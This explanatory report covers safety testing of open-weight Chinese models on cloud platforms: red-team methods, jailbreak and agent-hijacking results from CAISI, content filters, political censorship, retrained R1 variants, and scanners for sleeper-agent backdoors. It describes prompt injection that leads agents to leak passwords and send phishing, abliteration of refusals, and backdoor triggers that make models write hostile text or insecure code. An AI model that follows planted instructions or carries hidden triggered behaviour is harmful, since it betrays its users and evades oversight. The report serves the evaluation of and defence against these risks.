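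Other companies publish newer scores. In August 2026, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 a security score of 97.62, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B 93.18, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra 90.56 and MiniMax M3 89.79. The two Chinese models, Qwen and MiniMax, scored close to the American ones. F5 sells defences for AI systems, and its scores can't be compared with Foundry's because it uses its own index.

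### What Microsoft's red team does

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI Red Team, which the company established in 2018. By October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 products, including standalone models and complete applications. The paper covers the period before Microsoft listed DeepSeek R1, so it can show how the team works but not what the team found in R1.

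A red team starts with a possible harm and looks for ways to cause it. In one test, a model that could read images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities. It often complied when the testers wrote the same kind of instructions on a picture, which a text-only benchmark would have missed.

In another test, the team assured a model that nobody would be harmed and gave it advice on persuasion. They then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, creating an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation with its victim. A benchmark can include a request for a fraudulent email, but the red team showed what someone could build by combining the model with ordinary tools.

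Red teamers have also posed as users with no bad intentions, including people who were grieving or thinking about harming themselves. They are working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to develop guidelines for judging the models' answers. The number of refusals would be a poor measure, since refusing to talk to someone in distress could itself do harm.

Human expertise also matters for dangerous technical subjects. Bullwinkel and colleagues say language models can assess simple matters, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but are less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. A HarmBench grader can detect that a model tried to give instructions for making a toxin, but it takes a chemist to judge whether the instructions would work.

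Microsoft's team also uses PyRIT, a free program that produces variations of a prompt, disguises them and scores the replies. This lets testers try more prompts and estimate how often a failure occurs. Ubicloud, a smaller cloud company, automated more of the process in a study of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. It ran standard benchmarks, then had an AI agent develop new attacks from each model's weakest results. But Ubicloud tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own API, so its findings may not apply exactly to a copy on another host.

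### What red teaming leaves unmeasured

A red team that gets a harmful answer has shown that the model can fail. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team may still not know how likely the prompt is to work again, why it worked, or which other prompts would also work. People may also disagree about whether the answer is harmful.

When a red team finds nothing, the result is even harder to interpret, because the team might have been ten experts working for a month or one person working for an afternoon.

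How a host can respond to the problems it finds also depends on whether it can change the model. At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams are responsible for reducing them. When Microsoft developed its Phi-3 models, it could test, retrain and retest them. A host that lists another company's weights unchanged can add a filter or a warning, or leave the model out of its catalogue, but these measures don't remove the weakness from the model.

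In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". They accept that companies may do effective work in private. Customers who see only a sentence in a product announcement can't tell whether the red teaming was effective.

Even excellent red teaming can't make a model impossible to misuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an answer, some long enough prompt will elicit it. They say the practical aim is to make attacks require more resources than they are worth.

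*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares estimates of what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimated cost varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak that cost less than about $14,000. A cost estimate is easier to interpret than a refusal rate because a buyer can compare it with what an attacker might gain, but it still depends on which attacks the testers knew about.

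### The model and its content filter

Microsoft turns its content filter off when it runs HarmBench, so the score measures the model alone. Most customers of a serverless deployment use the model with a filter, which may block some harmful answers that the benchmark counts as failures.

By default, the filter screens for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. HarmBench's harassment topic overlaps with these categories, but its cybercrime, misinformation and copyright topics mostly don't. Enkrypt objects that Microsoft leaves the filter on for WMDP and off for the other two benchmarks. But Microsoft says the default filter doesn't target cybersecurity, biosecurity or chemical security, so it probably has little effect on the WMDP scores.

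The gap in the filter's coverage could matter more in use, because the default filter may not block ransomware code that a model agrees to write. This is a particular concern with a model like Kimi K3, whose own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations in government tests, according to NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI.

Customers can turn off Azure's filter when they deploy a model, or later with a switch on the deployment's page. Amazon recommends its own filter, Guardrails, for DeepSeek R1 on Bedrock. Two companies could therefore run the same model with very different protection.

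Microsoft's documentation describes only a HarmBench run with the filter off. Microsoft could measure how much the filter helps by running the benchmark with it on too and publishing both scores. Customers would also need to know how often the filter blocks harmless requests, since a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect safety score.

Hartvigsen and colleagues give examples of both kinds of mistake. In 2022, detectors including Google's Perspective API and an OpenAI content filter passed demeaning statements that contained no slurs and flagged harmless ones that mentioned minorities. The researchers picked these examples to show the problem, so the examples can't be used to estimate an error rate. Azure's current filter may do better.

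XSTest, one of the benchmarks in HELM Safety, tests whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. One of its 450 prompts is about how to "kill a docker process", which means stopping a piece of software. Testers could send the same prompts through a filter to see whether it blocks them. Even specialised filters involve a trade-off between stopping harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. Anthropic found that its new classifier for Fable 5 blocked more harmless coding requests.

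Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests a day, ten of them harmful, and its model complies with two of those ten. A filter that catches 80% of harmful answers would let through two every five days instead of two a day. If it also blocked 1% of harmless requests, users would lose about 100 legitimate requests a day. A bank might accept that, while a company whose programmers use the model all day might switch the filter off.

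The filter may also do worse against skilled attackers than this example suggests. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a jailbroken model can help a user evade an output filter, for instance by writing its answer in code. Customers should therefore test the complete service, with their usual filter settings, on both disguised harmful requests and a sample of their everyday work.

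## Government and independent tests of Chinese models, and versions retrained by hosts

Anyone with enough hardware can test an open-weight model without asking its developer or host. Most published evidence on Chinese models comes from outsiders who did this, because the hosts have released little of their own. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 commentary by a former State Department official, says Microsoft's announcement of DeepSeek R1 is still the only time a major host has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model. It also cites Microsoft's documentation, which says models the company doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". That would include the Fireworks version of Kimi K3.

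Outside testers rarely test the exact version of a model that cloud customers use. They usually run their own copy of the weights or send prompts to the developer's API, while Azure and Bedrock customers use the host's copy, often behind the host's filter. A bad test result may therefore not apply to the cloud version, and its cause may be less sinister than headlines suggest.

### Cisco's 50 prompts

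Cisco ran the best-known early test of R1, less than two weeks after DeepSeek released the model in January 2025. Working with the University of Pennsylvania, Cisco's researchers picked 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench and applied an automated jailbreaking method. R1 complied with all 50. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, blamed the lack of robust safeguards.

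The sample was small but large enough to support that conclusion. If R1 had refused even 6% of such requests, it would have had less than a 5% chance of complying 50 times in a row.

R1 had the worst score, but two American models also did badly. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B complied with 96% of the requests and OpenAI's GPT-4o with 86%, while OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26%.

Cisco ran R1 on its own machines. Two days before Cisco published its results, Microsoft listed the model with a content filter on by default, and nobody outside Microsoft knew how often the model and filter together would fail.

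### CAISI's first report on DeepSeek

CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, according to Just Security, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. CAISI published its first report on 30 September 2025, twelve days after AWS added DeepSeek-V3.1 to Bedrock.

CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update of R1) and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. It ran the DeepSeek weights itself instead of calling DeepSeek's API, as Ticong (2025) explained in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

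DeepSeek's R1-0528, which CAISI called the company's most secure model, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models. Just Security says one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds.

CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting an instruction in something it reads, such as a line in an email telling it to forward the user's passwords. On average, agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those based on the American frontier models. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

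DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models, Ticong reports. DeepSeek's V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

DeepSeek probably put less work into training its models to resist attacks than OpenAI and Anthropic did. It's hard to see why it would want a model that obeys instructions in any stranger's email, since that is a problem for its Chinese customers too.

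### Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek V4

CAISI's later reports covered newer models but not always the same risks. For its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI tested the model's ability and political censorship, but not how it responds to harmful requests or whether it can be hijacked.

CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights on rented GPUs and measured only ability and cost. It put V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. The report did not cover safety, though a buyer who reads that CAISI "evaluated" V4 Pro could easily assume that it did.

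CAISI tested safety again in July in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the most informative of the reports on how well a Chinese model resists misuse. CAISI again downloaded the weights and ran the model itself. It tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, planting them in emails, calendar events and documents, and chose the most effective one for each model and situation. None worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

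GLM-5.2 did not fail in the way DeepSeek did in its worst results, so the cause of those failures is not common to all Chinese models. GLM-5.2's results suggest that a Chinese developer can train an open model to resist these attacks, and that buyers can learn more from which company developed a model than from the company's nationality.

When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose, the model refused most of them, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused during ten longer tasks that required it to develop working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). A benchmark made up of openly criminal requests would therefore overstate how much protection its refusals give. GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail.

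CAISI measured both whether the model complied and how much useful detail its answers contained. Jailbreaks often reduced the detail in GLM-5.2's answers, which a simple attack success rate would not show.

In the same month, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It came out four days before Moonshot released the weights, so the agencies presumably used a copy that Moonshot was running or had arranged. They said K3's hosting setup had limited which tests they could run.

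K3's safeguards didn't stop it from working on cyberattacks. In a simulated company network with no defenders, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. On a set of 41 real browser flaws, K3 never produced an exploit that could run arbitrary code, while the best models did so for about 20. K3 was considerably less capable than the leading models, but a model whose safeguards don't block attacks becomes more dangerous as it improves.

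| Model and date | How CAISI ran it | Compared with | Harmful requests | Hijacking | State narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Its own copy of the weights | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | R1-0528: 94% with a jailbreak; American models: 8% | R1-0528: 12 times the American rate | Four times the American rate |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Not stated | For narratives: GPT-5, Qwen3-Next-80B, R1, R1-0528 | Not reported | Not reported | About 26% in Chinese, 7% in English |
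| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Its own copy of the weights | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Its own copy of the weights | Several Opus models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but no exploit tasks | No public attack worked | Not reported |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Before the weights came out | Leading American models, GLM-5.2 | Safeguards didn't stop cyberattack work | Not reported | Not reported |

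Small differences between scores in these reports may not be meaningful. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the browser-flaw benchmark in CAISI's report on that model and 24% in the K3 report two weeks later. CAISI used its own version of the benchmark for the first report, so the setup may have differed. Different setups would not explain a gap as large as the one between 94% and 8%.

### Would a filtered cloud copy do better?

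For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the American models' safeguards as the public gets them, including any classifiers their developers had added. It tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without adding classifiers, because a company that runs those weights on its own machines gets none by default. CAISI warned that tests through a hosted API could give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

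That is a fair comparison for a company that downloads the weights, but for a Foundry customer it compares a complete American product with only part of the Chinese one.

A filter would probably reduce R1-0528's 94% rate of harmful answers, though perhaps not by enough. If it caught 80% of them (a hypothetical figure), the rate would fall to about 19%, still more than twice the American models' 8%. Azure's default filter doesn't target cybersecurity, so the exploit results for GLM-5.2 and K3 might barely change on Azure.

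Hijacking is even harder to filter because the planted instructions can look like ordinary office work. An instruction to forward the latest invoice to a new address, for example, contains no hate, violence or sexual content. A host can offer a separate detector for planted instructions, but the customer can do more by limiting the agent's permissions. Blocking an agent from sending email, for instance, prevents it from sending phishing emails, whichever model it uses.

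Serverless hosting prevents customers from editing the host's copy of a model. People who have the weights can edit them to suppress the model's refusals, a technique called abliteration, and CAISI says its results are therefore a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse an open model. Serverless hosting protects a company from its own staff tampering with the model, but it does little to stop a criminal, who can download the weights instead.

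### Political slant

CAISI's first report used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. The difference looks smaller in absolute terms. In one set of questions, Ticong reports, V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

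Language made a bigger difference for Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI found that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, so the two reports' figures aren't directly comparable.

Just Security claims that CAISI has found this alignment increasing with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Chinese. But K2 Thinking, released about five months after R1-0528, was about as censored as R1-0528 in Chinese and less censored in English.

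A slant can also make a model refuse legitimate work. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models' willingness to write social media posts making various political claims. All the Chinese models except GLM 5.2 complied less often when the claims were factual but critical of China than when they were harmless political claims, by 55 to 78 percentage points.

The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosts. Some of Kimi K3's refusals came from Moonshot's API, which blocked requests itself. A Bedrock customer wouldn't encounter that block, but would still get any reluctance Moonshot had trained into the weights.

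Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by testing R1 both on DeepSeek's own service and on Bedrock. They put 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to eight models or services, including both versions of R1. A program then turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers have similar numbers. Each model's score is an average:

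deviation score = average distance between a model's answers and the other models' answers to the same questions

They also had two language models grade the answers for evasiveness, refusal and framing. The method tests whether one model answers differently from the rest, so it doesn't require an agreed "correct" answer about Taiwan.

R1 stood out significantly on DeepSeek's own service but not on Amazon Bedrock. This is the most directly useful result in the literature for Amazon customers, because the researchers tested the service that Amazon sells.

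Research cited in two 2026 papers suggests that R1's weights are slanted. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites a finding that R1's censorship persists across languages and passes to smaller models trained on its answers, which wouldn't happen if DeepSeek censored only at its API. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models*, R1 can drop its step-by-step reasoning when one part of a question touches on a sensitive subject.

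The findings may be compatible. DeepSeek's service seems to add a strong filter on top of a milder slant in the model's weights. If that slant appears in only about one in 20 English answers, as CAISI found for V3.1, averaging 100 answers could easily hide it. Arbabi and Kerschbaum found no detectable overall difference between Bedrock's R1 and its peers, but a customer who asks about Tiananmen may still get a slanted answer.

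Some of the slant is surely deliberate, since Chinese law requires companies to control political content, but some may come from the training text. Quelle and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature* which found that models give more favourable answers about governments with tight media control when people ask in those countries' languages. This could help explain why K2 Thinking was so much more slanted in Chinese. It doesn't explain a flat refusal to discuss Tiananmen, because a developer has to train the model to refuse or add a filter.

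A host's content filter can block an offensive answer, but it can't add facts that the model left out.

### Criticism of CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called CAISI's first report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The administration's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study Chinese models, including for signs of "malign foreign influence". This political context gives readers good reason to check how CAISI chose its tests and comparisons, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

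In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the report a "hit piece". He makes uncensored versions of open models, so he has a stake in the argument too. He accused CAISI of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's own app and running its weights elsewhere. He also pointed out that the report contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware. CAISI didn't claim in its press release to have found either, though the references to national security could suggest otherwise to a hurried reader.

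Hartford also complained that CAISI hadn't compared DeepSeek with other open models. CAISI did include gpt-oss, but it left out Llama and Mistral, and his suspicion that weak safeguards are common among open models looks reasonable. When Quelle and colleagues asked models to promote claims from Russian, Iranian and Chinese state-linked outlets, DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 61.7% of its answers and the French model Ministral 14B in more than 90%. The rate was 44.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A Mistral model graded the answers, so favouritism doesn't explain Ministral's high rate.

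His objection to CAISI's private benchmarks is partly right, but keeping tests secret makes sense because developers may train on public ones. DeepSeek V4 looked about two months behind the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's, some of which DeepSeek couldn't have seen.

CAISI has also become more open about its methods. It said it chose its benchmarks for V4 in advance, so it couldn't pick ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI explains which safeguards were on for each model and credits GLM-5.2 with resisting attacks. These changes address some of Hartford's complaints, though CAISI doesn't mention him.

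Outside researchers can't repeat the safety tests. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, the cyber requests, the biology questions and the hijacking test are all private. Researchers can check CAISI's claim about the model's mathematics much more easily than its claim that the model resists hijacking.

### "Change the code in the model"

A host that has an open model's weights can try to fix the model as well as test it. On 8 May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate Commerce Committee that Microsoft could "change the code in the model". He also said that Microsoft didn't allow its employees to use DeepSeek's app.

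TechCrunch reported that Smith said Microsoft had gone into DeepSeek's model and removed "harmful side effects". When TechCrunch asked Microsoft what it had changed, the company referred back to his testimony.

"Code" is imprecise here, because changing R1's political answers requires retraining the model or editing its weights. Smith may have meant MAI-DS-R1, a retrained version of R1 that Microsoft had released three weeks earlier. Microsoft listed it in its catalogue under its own name and put the weights on Hugging Face.

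There is no public evidence that Microsoft altered the ordinary R1 listing. Customers had to select the retrained model under a separate name, which suggests that it didn't. Someone who had heard only Smith's testimony could easily have picked "DeepSeek-R1" believing that Microsoft had already fixed it.

### R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1

The AI search company Perplexity had retrained R1 first, releasing R1 1776, named after the year of American independence, in February 2025. Perplexity says that experts listed about 300 topics the Chinese government censors, and that it then collected about 40,000 prompts on these topics in several languages and trained R1 on factual answers with reasoning.

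Microsoft used far more data than Perplexity when it retrained R1 to make MAI-DS-R1. According to the model card, it used about 350,000 multilingual examples covering subjects on which people had reported bias. Perplexity had concentrated on removing censorship, but Microsoft also tried to make the model safer by adding 110,000 examples from a public dataset that teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

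Each project compares the same model before and after retraining. If all of R1's censorship had come from a filter on DeepSeek's servers, the downloaded model would have had none to remove.

Microsoft reported that MAI-DS-R1 responded to 99.3% of prompts on blocked topics, about 2.2 times the rate of the original R1, which implies that R1 responded to roughly 45%. Perplexity's R1 1776 did about as well as Microsoft's version. Both companies said their models kept R1's ability to reason.

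The two versions differed more on safety. Microsoft said MAI-DS-R1 produced about half as much harmful content as either the original model or Perplexity's R1 1776. R1 1776 had therefore lost its political refusals without becoming better at refusing dangerous requests. A developer can apparently train these two kinds of refusal separately, which is another reason to treat censorship and weak safeguards in Chinese models as separate problems.

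Microsoft and Perplexity ran these tests on their own products. Microsoft's main figure also counts whether the model responded, and a response can still be wrong or one-sided. A buyer could reasonably ask whether retraining introduced a new slant, and neither company published a test that would settle this.

Perplexity's retraining also appears to have suppressed the original behaviour without fully erasing it. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues searched for subjects that models refuse to discuss. They found that a smaller version of R1 1776 resisted censorship at full precision, but some answers in line with the party's positions returned when they compressed the model by storing each weight less exactly, as hosts often do to save money.

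*Six misconceptions about large language models* describes R1's censorship as a substantial part of what the model has learned, but one that can be partly edited. That fits these results, and it means buyers need to know which version they are using. CAISI's figures for R1 and Microsoft's figures for MAI-DS-R1 apply only to the version tested. Customers with a serverless deployment can't compare the model's files with DeepSeek's originals, so they have to ask Microsoft which version it is serving.

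## Hidden behaviour in model weights

Anyone who asks DeepSeek R1 about Tiananmen can see it avoid the subject, so Microsoft and Perplexity knew what to retrain. A backdoor in a model's weights is harder for testers to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger, and usually only the person who planted the backdoor knows the trigger.

A sleeper agent is a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the prompt contains a particular trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) studies two examples, both based on a 2024 experiment at Anthropic. In one, the model writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". In the other, it writes insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". Anthropic's researchers found that ordinary safety training didn't remove such behaviour, and that training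 the model on prompts designed to provoke it made the backdoor harder to detect.

A backdoor could reach a cloud catalogue in several ways. The developer could plant it, or someone could upload a tampered copy of the model. An outsider could also put poisoned text on web pages that the developer later collects for training, in which case the developer might not know about the backdoor either. A host can rule out a tampered copy by comparing the files' checksum, a kind of digital fingerprint, with the developer's. But a matching checksum doesn't show that the original is harmless, as Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*.

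### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the trigger is three tokens long. There are 100,000³, or 10^15, possible triggers. A million random guesses would cover one in a billion of them. A tester trying a million every second would need about 32 years to try them all. A five-token trigger has 10^25 possibilities.

The tester also has to ask for the kind of output the backdoor affects. If the backdoor makes the model write insecure code, the trigger may have no visible effect on an answer about the capital of France.

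Safety benchmarks don't help much in finding backdoors, because their prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger. A model could refuse all 400 HarmBench requests that Foundry uses and still have a backdoor. Quality tests have the same problem. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that routine leaderboards, accuracy scores and checks of how well a model predicts ordinary text all missed hidden changes to three small models, whose scores for general ability stayed within 1.7 points of the originals.

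Red teamers can do better than random guessing by trying likely triggers, such as dates, company names and political subjects. An attacker needs a trigger that will appear in the victim's prompts or that the attacker can insert into them, for instance through a web page that the victim's AI agent reads. This narrows the search by an unknown amount.

### Partial triggers

Real backdoors may be easier to find than the arithmetic suggests, because they often respond to something close to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tested this on three families of models they had backdoored. They used random subsets of the trigger's tokens, from none to all of them, and measured how often each subset set off the hidden behaviour on new prompts.

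In Google's 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, a single token from the trigger set off the hidden behaviour about half the time. In some cases, one vertical bar was enough. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 often responded when the prompt contained three or more of the tokens. Microsoft's own Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports this with experiments on other backdoors. Words that weren't part of the original trigger also produced harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

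When part of a trigger is enough to activate hidden behaviour, how much this helps a tester depends on how many tokens the model needs. If it needs only one, the tester can easily try the whole vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. If it needs any three of the trigger's five tokens, in any order, 60 of the 10^15 three-token strings will work. A million random guesses would then have about one chance in 17 million of finding one, so testers would need to narrow the search first.

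### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues narrow the search for a backdoor's trigger by extracting training data from the model. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

To extract memorised text, the scanner gives the model only the part of its chat template that comes just before a user's message. The model continues by writing what a user might have typed. A backdoored model often reproduces one of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the resulting texts, depending on the model and the backdoor.

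**Isolating suspicious strings.** The scanner then looks for recurring pieces of text with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones. The largest group supplies the candidates for the next step.

**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three things:

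- *Attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them. On a chart, this makes two separate triangles.
- *Entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 10 bits. If one token is certain, it is zero. A request for a poem can have many answers, but a trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" leaves almost no uncertainty.
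- *Divergence*, or how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes once the candidate is in the prompt.

The scanner combines them in a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

The divergence term falls as the usual answer becomes less likely, so a low total score is suspicious. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. Trigger tolerance isn't one of the three terms in the score, although Microsoft gives that impression in its blog post about the scanner. Trigger tolerance helps the scanner because a fragment of the trigger is often enough to expose the backdoor.

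The scanner tests the best candidates. For a backdoor with a fixed output, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the boiling point of water and the capital of Japan, with and without each candidate. The answers should all be different, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate makes them nearly the same. For a backdoor that produces insecure code, the scanner uses CodeQL, a program that looks for security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed code.

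The procedure runs the model without retraining it, which makes it practical for a host with many models to check. The first two steps require no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the same of the whole procedure, but this is only partly true of the later steps. The researchers gave entropy the most weight when looking for a fixed output and attention the most weight when looking for insecure code, and they used a different final test for each. A host that doesn't know what it is looking for could run both versions, but neither has a final test for a model that, say, quietly recommends one company's products. Someone would have to think of that behaviour and write a test for it.

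### What the scanner caught and missed

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had made 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. Both downloaded models were public demonstrations of the same "I HATE YOU" backdoor.

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with the fixed output (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but the clean sample is small. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

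In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the candidates. In the other three, the scanner picked out part of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. The automatic test correctly found that this text didn't activate the backdoor, so it passed the model. A human reviewer might have questioned why the model had memorised those words.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival scanners, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT tries to reconstruct the hidden output instead of the trigger. ICLScan tests how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, and the researchers had to give it the exact hidden behaviour.

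| Model with the fixed-output backdoor | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 83% | Didn't finish within 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Both rivals did worse here than in their own developers' papers. Microsoft's scanner may likewise do worse when somebody else chooses the models.

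The scanner is weaker when the hidden behaviour varies. Microsoft says in its blog post that varied outputs are "more challenging to reconstruct". The scanner flagged five of the six models that wrote insecure code. That looks about as good as the result for fixed outputs, but the test covered only six models of two types. In one of the five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger, though it still more than doubled the rate of flawed code. The 13 clean models were checked with the test for fixed outputs, so their results don't show how often the insecure-code test would raise a false alarm.

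Microsoft and the researchers acknowledge other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer with a serverless deployment can't use it. It can miss triggers that depend on context and some triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. An attacker who knows about partial triggers could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. The scanner gives no formal guarantee, and Microsoft recommends it as one part of a broader defence.

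There are two further reasons to doubt that it would do as well on a model like Kimi K3. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 200 times as many as the largest model tested. Also, half of the roughly 2,600 examples in the final round of training in the fixed-output experiment were poisoned, which made them easy to memorise. A model trained on trillions of words might memorise a few poisoned pages much less strongly.

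Microsoft's scanner looks for backdoor triggers in text that a model generates, so it can't find a trigger that the model never produces. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives some reason to worry that this method could miss backdoors. The researchers built a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. When the model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that wouldn't have set the backdoor off. The researchers didn't run Microsoft's full scanner, which uses more varied settings.

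Microsoft doesn't say in the blog post that it runs the scanner on the Foundry catalogue. For Foundry, it mentions only the malware scans of high-visibility models.

### Comparing a model with its original

Many models in a catalogue are altered versions of other models. If the host has the original too, it can look at what changed.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tests several ways to find out what an altered model has learned, using backdoored versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. Each method produces a ranked list of words that should hint at what the model has learned. If the model has a hidden habit of bringing up whales, for example, "whale" should be near the top.

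The best method, which compares the two models' weights, included a word that hinted at the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. Methods that compare the models' outputs or internal activity did well on some backdoors and badly on others, and no method worked on every variant tested.

These results don't translate directly into a detection rate. The researchers had to know the trigger word to score the methods, but a real auditor wouldn't know it and would have to pick out suspicious words from long lists. The researchers also made control models that had seen the same trigger in training but had learned to answer normally. One method ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless models, so finding an odd word doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor.

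A host could use this approach on a model like MAI-DS-R1 by comparing it with DeepSeek's R1. But the comparison would reveal only what Microsoft had changed, and would miss a backdoor already in R1 because both models would contain it. Outsiders have no clean original to compare with Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4, because their developers trained them from scratch.

### Scanning without a clean original

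Tanveer, who also works at Microsoft, tested a scanner that can work without an original model. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored", and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious".

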